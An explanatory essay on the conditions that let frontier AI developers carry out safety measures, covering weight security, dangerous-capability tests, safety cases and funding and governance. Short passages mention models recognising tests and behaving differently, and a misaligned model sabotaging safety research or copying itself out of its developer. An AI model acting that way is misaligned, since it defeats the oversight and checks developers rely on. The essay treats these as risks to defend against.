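# What makes AI safety measures implementable: institutional, financial and capacity constraints

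## What has to be in place before a safety measure can be carried out

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The best-known frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have all published plans for keeping their models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A developer can carry out such a plan only if it has a method that works, money, computing power (compute), skilled staff, and managers with the authority to hold a product back. Sometimes it also needs help from institutions outside the company.

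A safety measure is anything a developer does to reduce the risk of severe harm from its models. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts measures that act on a model or the software around it into five kinds. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests; run automated detectors on user inputs and model outputs; restrict access, by checking who its users are or releasing a model in stages; or give governments and other defenders information and tools. The list excludes company-wide matters such as organisational security and risk governance, but these are also safety measures, as are review by outsiders and the decision to delay a release.

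Developers set out which safety measures they will take, and when, in frontier safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual components. The company identifies how its models could cause a catastrophe, which the paper defines as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. It says how it will test for the capabilities that could lead to one. It states which safeguards go with each level of capability, often with a red line at which work must stop. Finally, it explains how it will hold itself to these commitments. When the paper was written, there was no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each company chose its own. Four companies had published frameworks by then, and another 13 had promised to do so by February 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when tests show that a model has crossed a capability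 threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

### Effective, promised, implementable, carried out

People often confuse four properties of a safety measure. A measure is effective if it would reduce the risk. It is promised if the developer has included it in a framework or another public commitment. It is implementable if a given developer can carry it out by a given date, with means it has or can obtain. The fourth property is whether the developer has carried it out. If it has, the measure was implementable for that developer, but none of the other properties guarantees another.

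Whether a safety measure can be carried out is a separate question from whether it would work. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, an article on why states keep or break treaties, recall that the members of the International Whaling Convention fully respected the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. That could be very effective, but a developer that promised the verification itself would be promising a technique nobody has. They warn that a company could rely on such a safeguard in its planning and find out too late that it cannot put the safeguard in place.

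Whether a safety measure can be implemented also depends on who would carry it out and when. A company with thousands of engineers may be able to implement a measure that a company with thirty cannot, and what either company can implement may change from one year to the next.

### Four groups of conditions

An enabling condition is something that must be in place before a developer can carry out a measure. Most fall into four groups.

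A safety measure also needs a technical method that works. Researchers have tried, for example, to delete dangerous knowledge from a model after training, a technique called unlearning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a little more training on a small dataset may restore what they removed. A company cannot fix this by doubling the budget of the team that applies unlearning, because the fix requires a better technique.

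The financial conditions for carrying out a safety measure are money and compute. The Forum mentions the idea of building separate models for separate fields, so that a model for medical diagnosis would lack the knowledge needed for weapons. Each model would cost money to develop and maintain. Compute is listed separately from money because developers use it for training, serving customers and safety research, and a shortage forces them to choose among these uses.

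Institutional conditions include who has authority inside the company, and the rules and competitors outside it. Alaga and colleagues point out that a safety team with staff and funding may still fail if the product team can overrule it. Outside the company, a law may require a measure or obstruct it, and a competitor may gain an advantage over the company that adopts it first.

Capacity means people, time and organisation. It differs from money because money takes time to turn into capacity. A company can approve fifty posts in a day but need a year or more to fill them with people who can do the work. Impossible deadlines are also capacity constraints, as is red tape that delays a team when it should act fast.

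The binding constraint is the missing condition that, once met, would let the measure go ahead. A grant does not help a developer that has the money for a safeguard but no working method. If the developer has the money and a method, but its managers fear losing customers to a rival, more research will not lead it to adopt the safeguard.

The closest thing to a published test of implementability for AI developers is the feasibility criterion in the rubric of Alaga and colleagues. The whole rubric has seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F, under three headings: effectiveness (would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it?), adherence (will the company follow it?) and assurance (can third parties confirm both?). Feasibility comes under adherence and asks how difficult the commitments are to meet. It has three indicators:

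- **Commitment difficulty.** Do the science and technology exist, or will they exist by the time the commitment falls due? Has anyone else done it?
- **Developer competence.** Does the company have the knowledge, skills and experience in-house? A record of similar work counts in its favour, and it can make up for gaps through partners, training or hiring.
- **Resources committed.** Does the company set aside enough time, funding and talent? Where a commitment depends on unusual collaborations or on favourable treatment by regulators, it needs social and political capital as well.

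Two related criteria apply within the company. Compliance covers clear responsibility, incentives for staff, monitoring and oversight, while empowerment covers access to resources and freedom from interference.

The rubric's designers concede that graders will have to rely on judgment and that the criteria probably do not deserve equal weight. The rubric has two further problems. Its resources indicator measures what a company allocates, so a company that cannot afford a safeguard gets the same poor grade as one that would rather spend the money on its next product. A company can also earn a good grade for feasibility by promising very little. Scholars of international law and politics have debated both problems since the 1990s, but about states rather than companies.

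### Why parties fail to keep their commitments

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They acknowledge that statistics can neither prove nor disprove this, but they adopt the assumption because it directs attention to fixable causes. They argue that deliberate violation is rare and that three other factors explain most failures to comply.

Unclear language can make a safety measure hard to carry out. A 1972 treaty allowed the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars only on the periphery of its territory, and it put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that was still the periphery. Readers of a safety framework that promises "adequate" safeguards can likewise disagree about what counts as adequate.

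States may also fail to comply with a treaty because they lack capacity. The article distinguishes duties to refrain from duties to act, a distinction that applies well to AI. A duty to refrain needs hardly any capacity, since every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a duty to act may need a great deal. To meet a treaty obligation to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, a state must change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors, technical judgment and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the regulated chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

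The remaining cause of noncompliance is that large changes take years, so a party assessed at one moment may be in breach even though it is on its way to compliance. The remedies for these causes are clearer rules, assistance, openness about performance and patience, with punishment playing only a small part.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but deny that this proves much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She hears no more wrong notes at their concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise tend to sign treaties they would have little trouble keeping. The important measure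 is therefore an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it.

Depth creates temptation. Suppose that a party gains *G* by cheating for one period, and that the others then punish it for *T* periods at a cost of *L* each. If it values next period's losses at a fraction *δ* of this period's, it will keep the agreement when

*G* ≤ *L* (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

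With *δ* at 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, the sum in brackets never exceeds 19, however long the punishment lasts. In their fuller model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment to hold. Even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty. States that cannot or will not punish cheating must settle for shallow agreements, which they will keep.

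Downs and colleagues test in two ways whether capacity and clarity are enough to explain compliance. If they were, many agreements should have changed behaviour sharply without any threat of punishment, but the researchers find few. The SALT II arms treaty, for instance, allowed the two superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The second test looks at who breaks the rules. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, the offenders were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor catches but saw no reason to restrain their own fishermen while others fished on. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose their cases as counterexamples. They are also uncertain about the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which had little enforcement behind them but coincided with the collapse of one of the parties.

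Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, finds that some European Union member states fail to comply with EU rules because they lack administrative capacity, and some because they have reasons to shirk. The Union first offers funds and transition periods, and keeps legal proceedings and sanctions in reserve. Tallberg concludes that the two approaches work best together.

Similar evidence would help show whether AI developers fail to carry out safety measures because they lack capacity or because they lack incentives. If the problem is capacity, failures should be concentrated among small and poor developers and become rarer once someone supplies the missing method, money or staff. If it is incentives, rich developers with a working method will also fail, especially when a rival is about to release a model, and help will make little difference until a penalty or an agreement changes those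 incentives. Clear duties to refrain are especially useful evidence, because a company that releases a model it promised not to release cannot easily blame a shortage of engineers. It might blame a shortage of money if it depends on its next product for income, and in that case the analogy with nuclear tests is weaker. A high rate of kept promises is inconclusive without knowing what the company would have done had it made none.

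### Four questions to ask of any measure

Together, the conditions and the dispute suggest four diagnostic questions, and a different camp in the AI safety debate has formed around the answer to each.

| Question | What is missing if the answer is no | What one camp answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method exist? | Research, and people able to do it | Often not yet: methods and skilled people are missing |
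| Can the developer obtain what it lacks? | Money, compute, staff, time or legal authority | Yes, if it is rich: it has the means and spends them elsewhere |
| Would it act if its rivals did not? | A rule or agreement that covers the rivals | No: a developer that acts alone loses ground |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Evaluators with skill, funds and access | Seldom: evaluators and regulators lack capacity |

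The four opinions are compatible. They differ only on which constraint limits a particular measure, and that varies a good deal between measures, as two examples show.

A filter against biological misuse uses a separate classifier to read requests and answers and block those that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The method exists, and the Frontier Model Forum counts such classifiers among the common measures. Their effectiveness is less certain, because the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines. A large developer has the engineers and mainly needs enough compute to run the filter continuously. It would probably install one even if its rivals did not, since the filter would inconvenience some biologists but would not affect most customers. Outsiders can test the filter by trying to get around it, though they cannot tell from an ordinary account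 whether every customer gets the same protection. No condition is obviously missing for a large company that runs its model on its own servers, so if such a company had no filter, its incentives would be the first explanation to examine. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot ensure that the filter is used, however much it spends, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

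Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model without its safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5, with the most capable states as the opponent at the top level. No developer has publicly shown a method for keeping such an attacker out while thousands of staff and millions of customers use the model every day. Developers also need things they cannot buy, such as a government's intelligence about the attackers. Strict isolation would slow a developer's research while rivals moved ahead, and its benefit depends on those rivals' security, because a spy who cannot steal one company's model may steal a similarly capable one from another. Protection is also hard to verify. A developer that published the details of its defences would help attackers, and a year without a known theft is weak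 evidence of security, since a skilled thief may leave no trace.

The weights example also shows how a missing method can hide other constraints. Until the method exists, nobody can observe whether the developer would pay for it or adopt it even if its rivals did not, and the developer gives up almost nothing by promising to adopt it some day.

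## The view that methods and skilled people are missing

Some researchers and developers argue that money cannot yet buy the most demanding safety measures, either because no technique exists or because the necessary skills take years to learn and can be learned in only a few workplaces. If they are right, rich and poor developers may fail to carry out a measure for the same reason.

The best evidence for the view comes from the protection of model weights, from tests for dangerous capabilities and from safety cases.

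### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the security levels SL1 to SL5. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing emails to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is meant to stop one of these classes and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

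| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them, elite outside testers, two independent layers of defence |
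| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, only extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers of defence |

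RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", mainly because customers use the models over the internet. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. An isolated computer is easier to defend, but customers cannot reach it. RAND therefore recommended developing devices that would run the model and return its answers through a very narrow interface, much as banks use sealed hardware to hold encryption keys. It also expected developers to need help from the national security community.

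This claim is limited because RAND left out measures that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. Most of what was missing in 2024 was therefore the engineering work of building the products. The experts also disagreed about how much protection was necessary. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a developer could carry out every measure on the SL5 list and still have its weights stolen.

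The most detailed later work comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025 and includes security engineers from frontier developers. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft requirements. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts research and training on a network with no outside connections and keeps the weights in isolated enclaves within that network. A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave would prevent a thief from taking the weights even if the other defences failed.

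The draft identifies several obstacles, and money would help with some more than others:

- **Chips.** AI chips would have to protect the weights even from an attacker who controlled the host computer or had the chip in hand. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late, whatever it offers to pay.
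- **Poisoned data.** An attacker could hide harmful content in the data that a developer brings in from outside. Reliable detection of such content is an unsolved research problem, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.
- **Links between sites.** It is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state. If not, staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.
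- **Vetting.** Private background checks may not be good enough to keep out spies. Governments can check people more thoroughly, but a developer may need classified contracts or a new law to get their help.

Only the detection of poisoned data clearly requires a scientific advance. Developers could overcome the chip problem by working with manufacturers early, and the vetting problem is institutional.

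Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND report, has since proposed a national programme to develop what is missing. He writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. He suggests that the American government first build small prototypes that would run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale SL5 data centres would then cost tens of billions of dollars, so funding would become a constraint once the missing methods exist.

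Even an SL5 data centre would not protect everything a spy might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model. A developer cannot lock this knowledge in an enclave, because it is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

Most developers are still far below SL5. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few might be starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since developers do not publish such assessments. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model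 through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began.

Missing methods cannot explain a lapse of that kind, because reviewing the security of suppliers is already part of SL2. They are also a weaker explanation for not reaching SL4 than for not reaching SL5. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, although one SL4 measure, hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, was not ready for production in 2024. It warned that SL4 would reduce a developer's productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels would. A developer that stays at SL3 may lack a method for some measures, but it may also be unwilling to slow its staff down.

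### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A developer that ties its safeguards to capability thresholds needs tests that show whether a model has crossed one. In a post about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests were often inconclusive.

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily. When a model failed these tests, Anthropic could argue that the model lacked the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. It can no longer make that argument, but a pass does not show that the risk is high, because a model may answer questions about a procedure correctly and still be of little use to a novice carrying it out in a laboratory.

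A better test would give people laboratory tasks and see whether those with access to the model do better than those without it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Evidence of high risk remains useful, because if the tested model helped people a great deal, its successors presumably would too. But the evidence of low risk that a developer needs to justify a release without extra safeguards soon goes out of date.

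Money can pay for more participants, which makes the result more precise, but it cannot easily shorten the laboratory work. The developer could instead hold back its next model until the trial ended. The trial is too slow partly because there is no faster test and partly because developers release models so quickly. Developers control that pace, though rivals put pressure on them.

Anthropic added safeguards despite the uncertainty. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. In May 2025 it activated protections that included classifiers to block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it later judged the costs to the company reasonable. The uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company, because Anthropic could not use inconclusive tests to persuade governments and other developers to act. It could also become a bigger problem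 inside the company if safeguards become very expensive, because precaution would then be harder to justify.

Anthropic was explaining why it had rewritten its policy, so it had a reason to emphasise the difficulties. Its account is still credible on this point, because a company that wanted to reassure the public would be unlikely to admit that it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low.

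### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could write one for an AI model. The case would state its scope (the system and uses it covers) and an objective that defines "safe enough". It would then argue that the system meets the objective, with evidence for each step.

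In one illustration, a model is safe enough if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is less than one in ten million per year. Nobody could confirm this by watching the model. If the yearly probability of such an event is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*, or 30 million years in this case. The developer therefore has to explain why the model could not or would not cause such an event.

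Buhl and colleagues describe four ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause serious harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. In 2024 they thought developers could already make reasonable arguments of the first kind, using capability tests as evidence, but they expected these arguments to stop working as models improved. Anthropic's results suggest that this had begun to happen for biology by early 2026.

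The other three arguments lacked well-established methods when Buhl and colleagues wrote. Users had easily bypassed safeguards that train a model to refuse harmful requests. Good behaviour in tests may also prove little if a model can recognise a test and behave differently. A convincing case might require an understanding of how the model works internally, which even its developers did not have.

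There is also no agreement on how strong a safety case must be. In 2024, experts already disagreed about how much assurance existing techniques provided, and Buhl and colleagues expected the disagreement to grow as systems became more capable. Without a common standard, a developer cannot tell when its case is complete, and one reviewer may accept a case that another would reject. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety in other industries, although most practitioners believe they do, so experience there cannot settle the matter.

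Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers write safety cases now, because practice is likely to be essential for improving the method. A developer can therefore keep a promise to write a safety case, but it may be unable to keep a promise to write an adequate one for a highly capable model. If it cannot write an adequate one, Buhl and colleagues argue that it should not deploy the model, and it can hold the model back without any new technique.

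### What 76 experts considered feasible

A survey seems to contradict the view that methods are missing. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 safety measures, including outside audits, input and output filters, unlearning, advanced information security and the sharing of safety cases with regulators. At least 91 per cent of the experts treated each measure as technically feasible, and 98 per cent did so for audits and filters.

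The researchers had drawn up a list of measures from the literature and refined it with the help of a workshop. They then invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seventy-six (25 per cent) completed the survey. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk. They could also answer "I don't know", or choose "not feasible" if they thought the science or technology was too immature for anyone to carry out the measure robustly.

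This design makes the feasibility figures look stronger than they are. The researchers appear to have counted everyone who did not choose "not feasible", so an expert did not have to call a measure feasible to be counted. They also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that it was carried out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions removed most of the institutional and capacity constraints. Only six participants (7.9 per cent) worked in industry, where they might have had to carry out such measures themselves. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have been too optimistic about feasibility for these reasons.

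The written comments were more cautious, though only 24 participants commented on feasibility. Several doubted that anyone could forecast a model's risks before training it, or that unlearning was robust enough. Participants most often answered "not feasible" for identity checks on customers (9 per cent), unlearning (8 per cent) and the sharing of safety cases (7 per cent).

The researchers described the measures broadly, which makes their survey easier to reconcile with the three examples. They asked about "advanced information security", which a developer at SL3 could claim to have, and did not ask about protection against the most capable states. A developer can share a safety case even if it is unconvincing, and can assess a model before release without reaching a clear answer. The experts could therefore reasonably call each measure feasible even though nobody knew how to achieve its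 most demanding version.

The survey's date also matters, because most of the fieldwork took place in August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models. Several participants thought at the time that risk assessment before release was feasible, particularly for biological and similar weapons. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding such assessments inconclusive because its models had become too good for the quick tests. Later experience supports the experts on filters, since Anthropic was running classifiers against biological misuse within a year of the survey.

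### People with the right experience

Developers also need people who can apply existing methods. In the RAND benchmarks, the staffing requirements change with each security level. At SL2, qualified staff must be available at all times. At SL3, the security team needs people who have dealt with attackers that pursue one target for months or years. SL4 requires more of this experience, the ability to find unreported software flaws, and knowledge of how intelligence agencies operate.

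A developer can hire capable engineers but cannot quickly give them this experience, much of which comes from working in government or at the few companies that states regularly attack. Higher salaries may move experienced people between employers without increasing how many there are. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack the most important AI systems in quarterly exercises, because commercial testers cannot reproduce the techniques of the most capable states.

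Vetting would further restrict the supply of skilled people. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require the highest of five clearance levels for anyone entering the most sensitive areas without an escort, and people there would work in pairs. Nevo writes that stricter private screening may also require changes to employment law, and cites the American nuclear industry as a precedent. A staffing shortage can therefore be an institutional constraint, because a developer may have found suitable people but lack the legal means to check them thoroughly.

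A developer could vet fewer people if it gave fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps a few dozen. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

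### Whether AI systems could do the work

If skilled people are scarce, AI systems might do some of the work instead. One of Anthropic's published goals is to find weaknesses in its systems with a largely automated method that outperforms the hundreds of people who have taken part in its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Another is to have AI search the records of its development work for signs of security threats or of misconduct by people or models. These are targets, and they don't show how much the company has achieved so far.

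Automation should help most where the method is known but there is too much work for people to do. Leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, according to Nevo, and no security team could examine all of it by hand. AI systems might also discover some of the missing methods. Buhl and colleagues included automated safety research among several young fields that could eventually provide evidence for safety cases, but thought it unclear whether any of them would succeed.

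Other delays would remain. An AI system cannot grant a security clearance, and there are limits to how much it can shorten a laboratory trial or the construction of a data centre. It also cannot make experts agree on how strong a safety case must be, though it might produce evidence that narrows their differences.

Developers would also need to know whether they could trust the results. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for this threat. A developer that used a model to check its successor would need independent evidence that the model had not sabotaged the checks, and ways to get that evidence are among the methods still missing.

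The same systems could also speed up the research that makes models more capable. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer to need SL5 most when it is close to fully automating AI research, because its models will then be especially valuable to a foreign state. New models might arrive faster while laboratory trials still take nearly as long, so trial results would be even further out of date.

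## The view that developers have the means and spend them elsewhere

Many safety measures need no new technique. Developers already know how to test a model for another month, hire more reviewers or give their safety researchers more chips. According to the second view, the largest developers have the means for most of these measures but prefer to spend the money, compute and time on their next product. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, wants the leading companies to stop putting their vast compute into improving models.

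Anthropic's accounts support the claim that developers have the money. The company published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and most other measures should cost far less.

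But Anthropic cannot spend all of that cash freely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that since late 2025 the company has agreed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, and that it owes the money whether or not its sales grow. Someone who thinks the problem is developers' priorities would reply that Anthropic chose to sign those contracts.

### Who pays and who benefits

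Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why a rich company might still spend too little. The argument concerns robustness, meaning the capacity of companies and institutions to keep functioning and respond well when prevention fails. It has five steps:

1. Developers profit from speed and scope: being first, gaining market share and securing a strong position. Society benefits from being able to absorb shocks, which brings a developer much less income.
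2. A developer that slows its work, narrows a release or keeps a response team on standby bears the cost, while the benefit is spread over everyone, including its rivals. Each developer would therefore rather let another one pay.
3. Managers gain from vague plans. A written trigger for action limits their discretion and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors.
4. Good triggers are expensive to design. The company must work through many scenarios and find reliable warning signs. False alarms damage its credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm accumulate.
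5. Monitoring needs steady funding. Without it, a warning system declines into occasional check-ins that give no early warning, and managers then see even less reason to pay for it.

A safety measure can be worth far more to the public than to the developer that pays for it. Suppose a measure costs a developer *c* and reduces the expected harm to everyone by *B*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. Society gains from the measure if *B* > *c*, but a developer that considers only its own finances will adopt it only if *sB* > *c*. If *s* is 2 per cent, a measure that costs $100 million must prevent more than $5 billion of expected harm before the developer profits from it.

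A developer would probably pay the smallest share of the damage in the worst disasters, because it cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The victims or their governments would bear the remaining losses.

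Mengesha gives reasons to expect underinvestment but does not measure what any company spends. The argument is also weaker for measures that protect the developer itself. A company has a commercial reason to guard its model weights, because if they are stolen it may lose its most valuable asset to a competitor. It has much less reason to pay for a response plan that mainly helps hospitals or power companies after an attack.

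### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that the company had put new products ahead of safety. *Fortune* reported that month, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything near 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

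This is the strongest case for the priority view. OpenAI had the means, since it had promised a share of compute it had already secured. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, it also had projects that needed the compute, because the team was asking for chips to run them. The wording of the pledge does leave some room for dispute. OpenAI had four years to deliver and did not publish a yearly schedule, so nobody outside could identify when it broke its word. The promised amount also became a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company grew. If the total had increased fivefold, that share would have been only 4 per cent.

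In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They used a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

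A lack of money cannot explain all of those zeros. Ten of the 16 signatories were large listed companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and at least five of them scored zero. But the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company may protect its model weights well without publishing how. The low scores therefore show that rich companies did not publish evidence about their security, although doing so would have cost them little, but the scores do not measure how much the companies spent on it.

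Anthropic's promise about its safety levels is harder to classify. In 2023 the company said it would define its fourth level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A lack of money was clearly not the obstacle. The company may have given the work a low priority, or it may not have known which tests would give a useful warning.

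Reports of shortened testing are easier to interpret, because a developer can lengthen a test by releasing the model later. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied that it had cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had become apparent only after two months.

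OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests that consist of thousands of standard questions, but it is a weaker answer for capabilities that people discover only by working with a model for a long time.

The law has changed since all of these cases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since 1 January 2026. A developer there that ignored its own framework would now be breaking the law as well as a voluntary commitment. New York has passed a similar law.

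The incentive to comply is still modest. The Californian law caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in that much about every eight minutes. Developers also write their own frameworks and can revise them. The law would have compelled OpenAI to keep its compute pledge only if the company had put it in its framework.

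### Who can turn a budget into a measure

Funding a safety measure does not ensure that anyone carries it out. Someone must also be able to hold back a launch, assign chips to the safety team and check whether staff followed the policy.

A board's formal power to stop a launch may be weak in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was not about a particular launch, but it showed that directors may be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors oppose. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee authority to delay a release until the committee was satisfied about safety. Such a committee is most useful if the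 chief executive expects it to use its power and cannot easily replace its members.

Anthropic's founders have unusually firm control. They jointly hold a share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who should form a majority of the board, although one of those seats has special rules. Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust is designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If so, whether Anthropic delays a dangerous model depends largely on what its founders want.

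Control over compute is equally important. A safety team with money cannot always rent chips elsewhere, because much of its work requires access to unreleased models that should not leave the company's servers. It depends on whoever allocates the company's own chips, who must weigh its requests against those of teams whose work will bring in revenue within months. Few outsiders can see the results, though Anthropic has disclosed that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one sample week.

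Internal audit could show directors whether the company follows its own rules. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett describes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and checks whether risk management works. It might discover that staff had skipped a required test or that a safety team had never received the chips it was promised. It could also give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, may come under managers' influence and can find problems only if they understand the work. Auditors also cannot force the board to act on their findings.

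### What investors add

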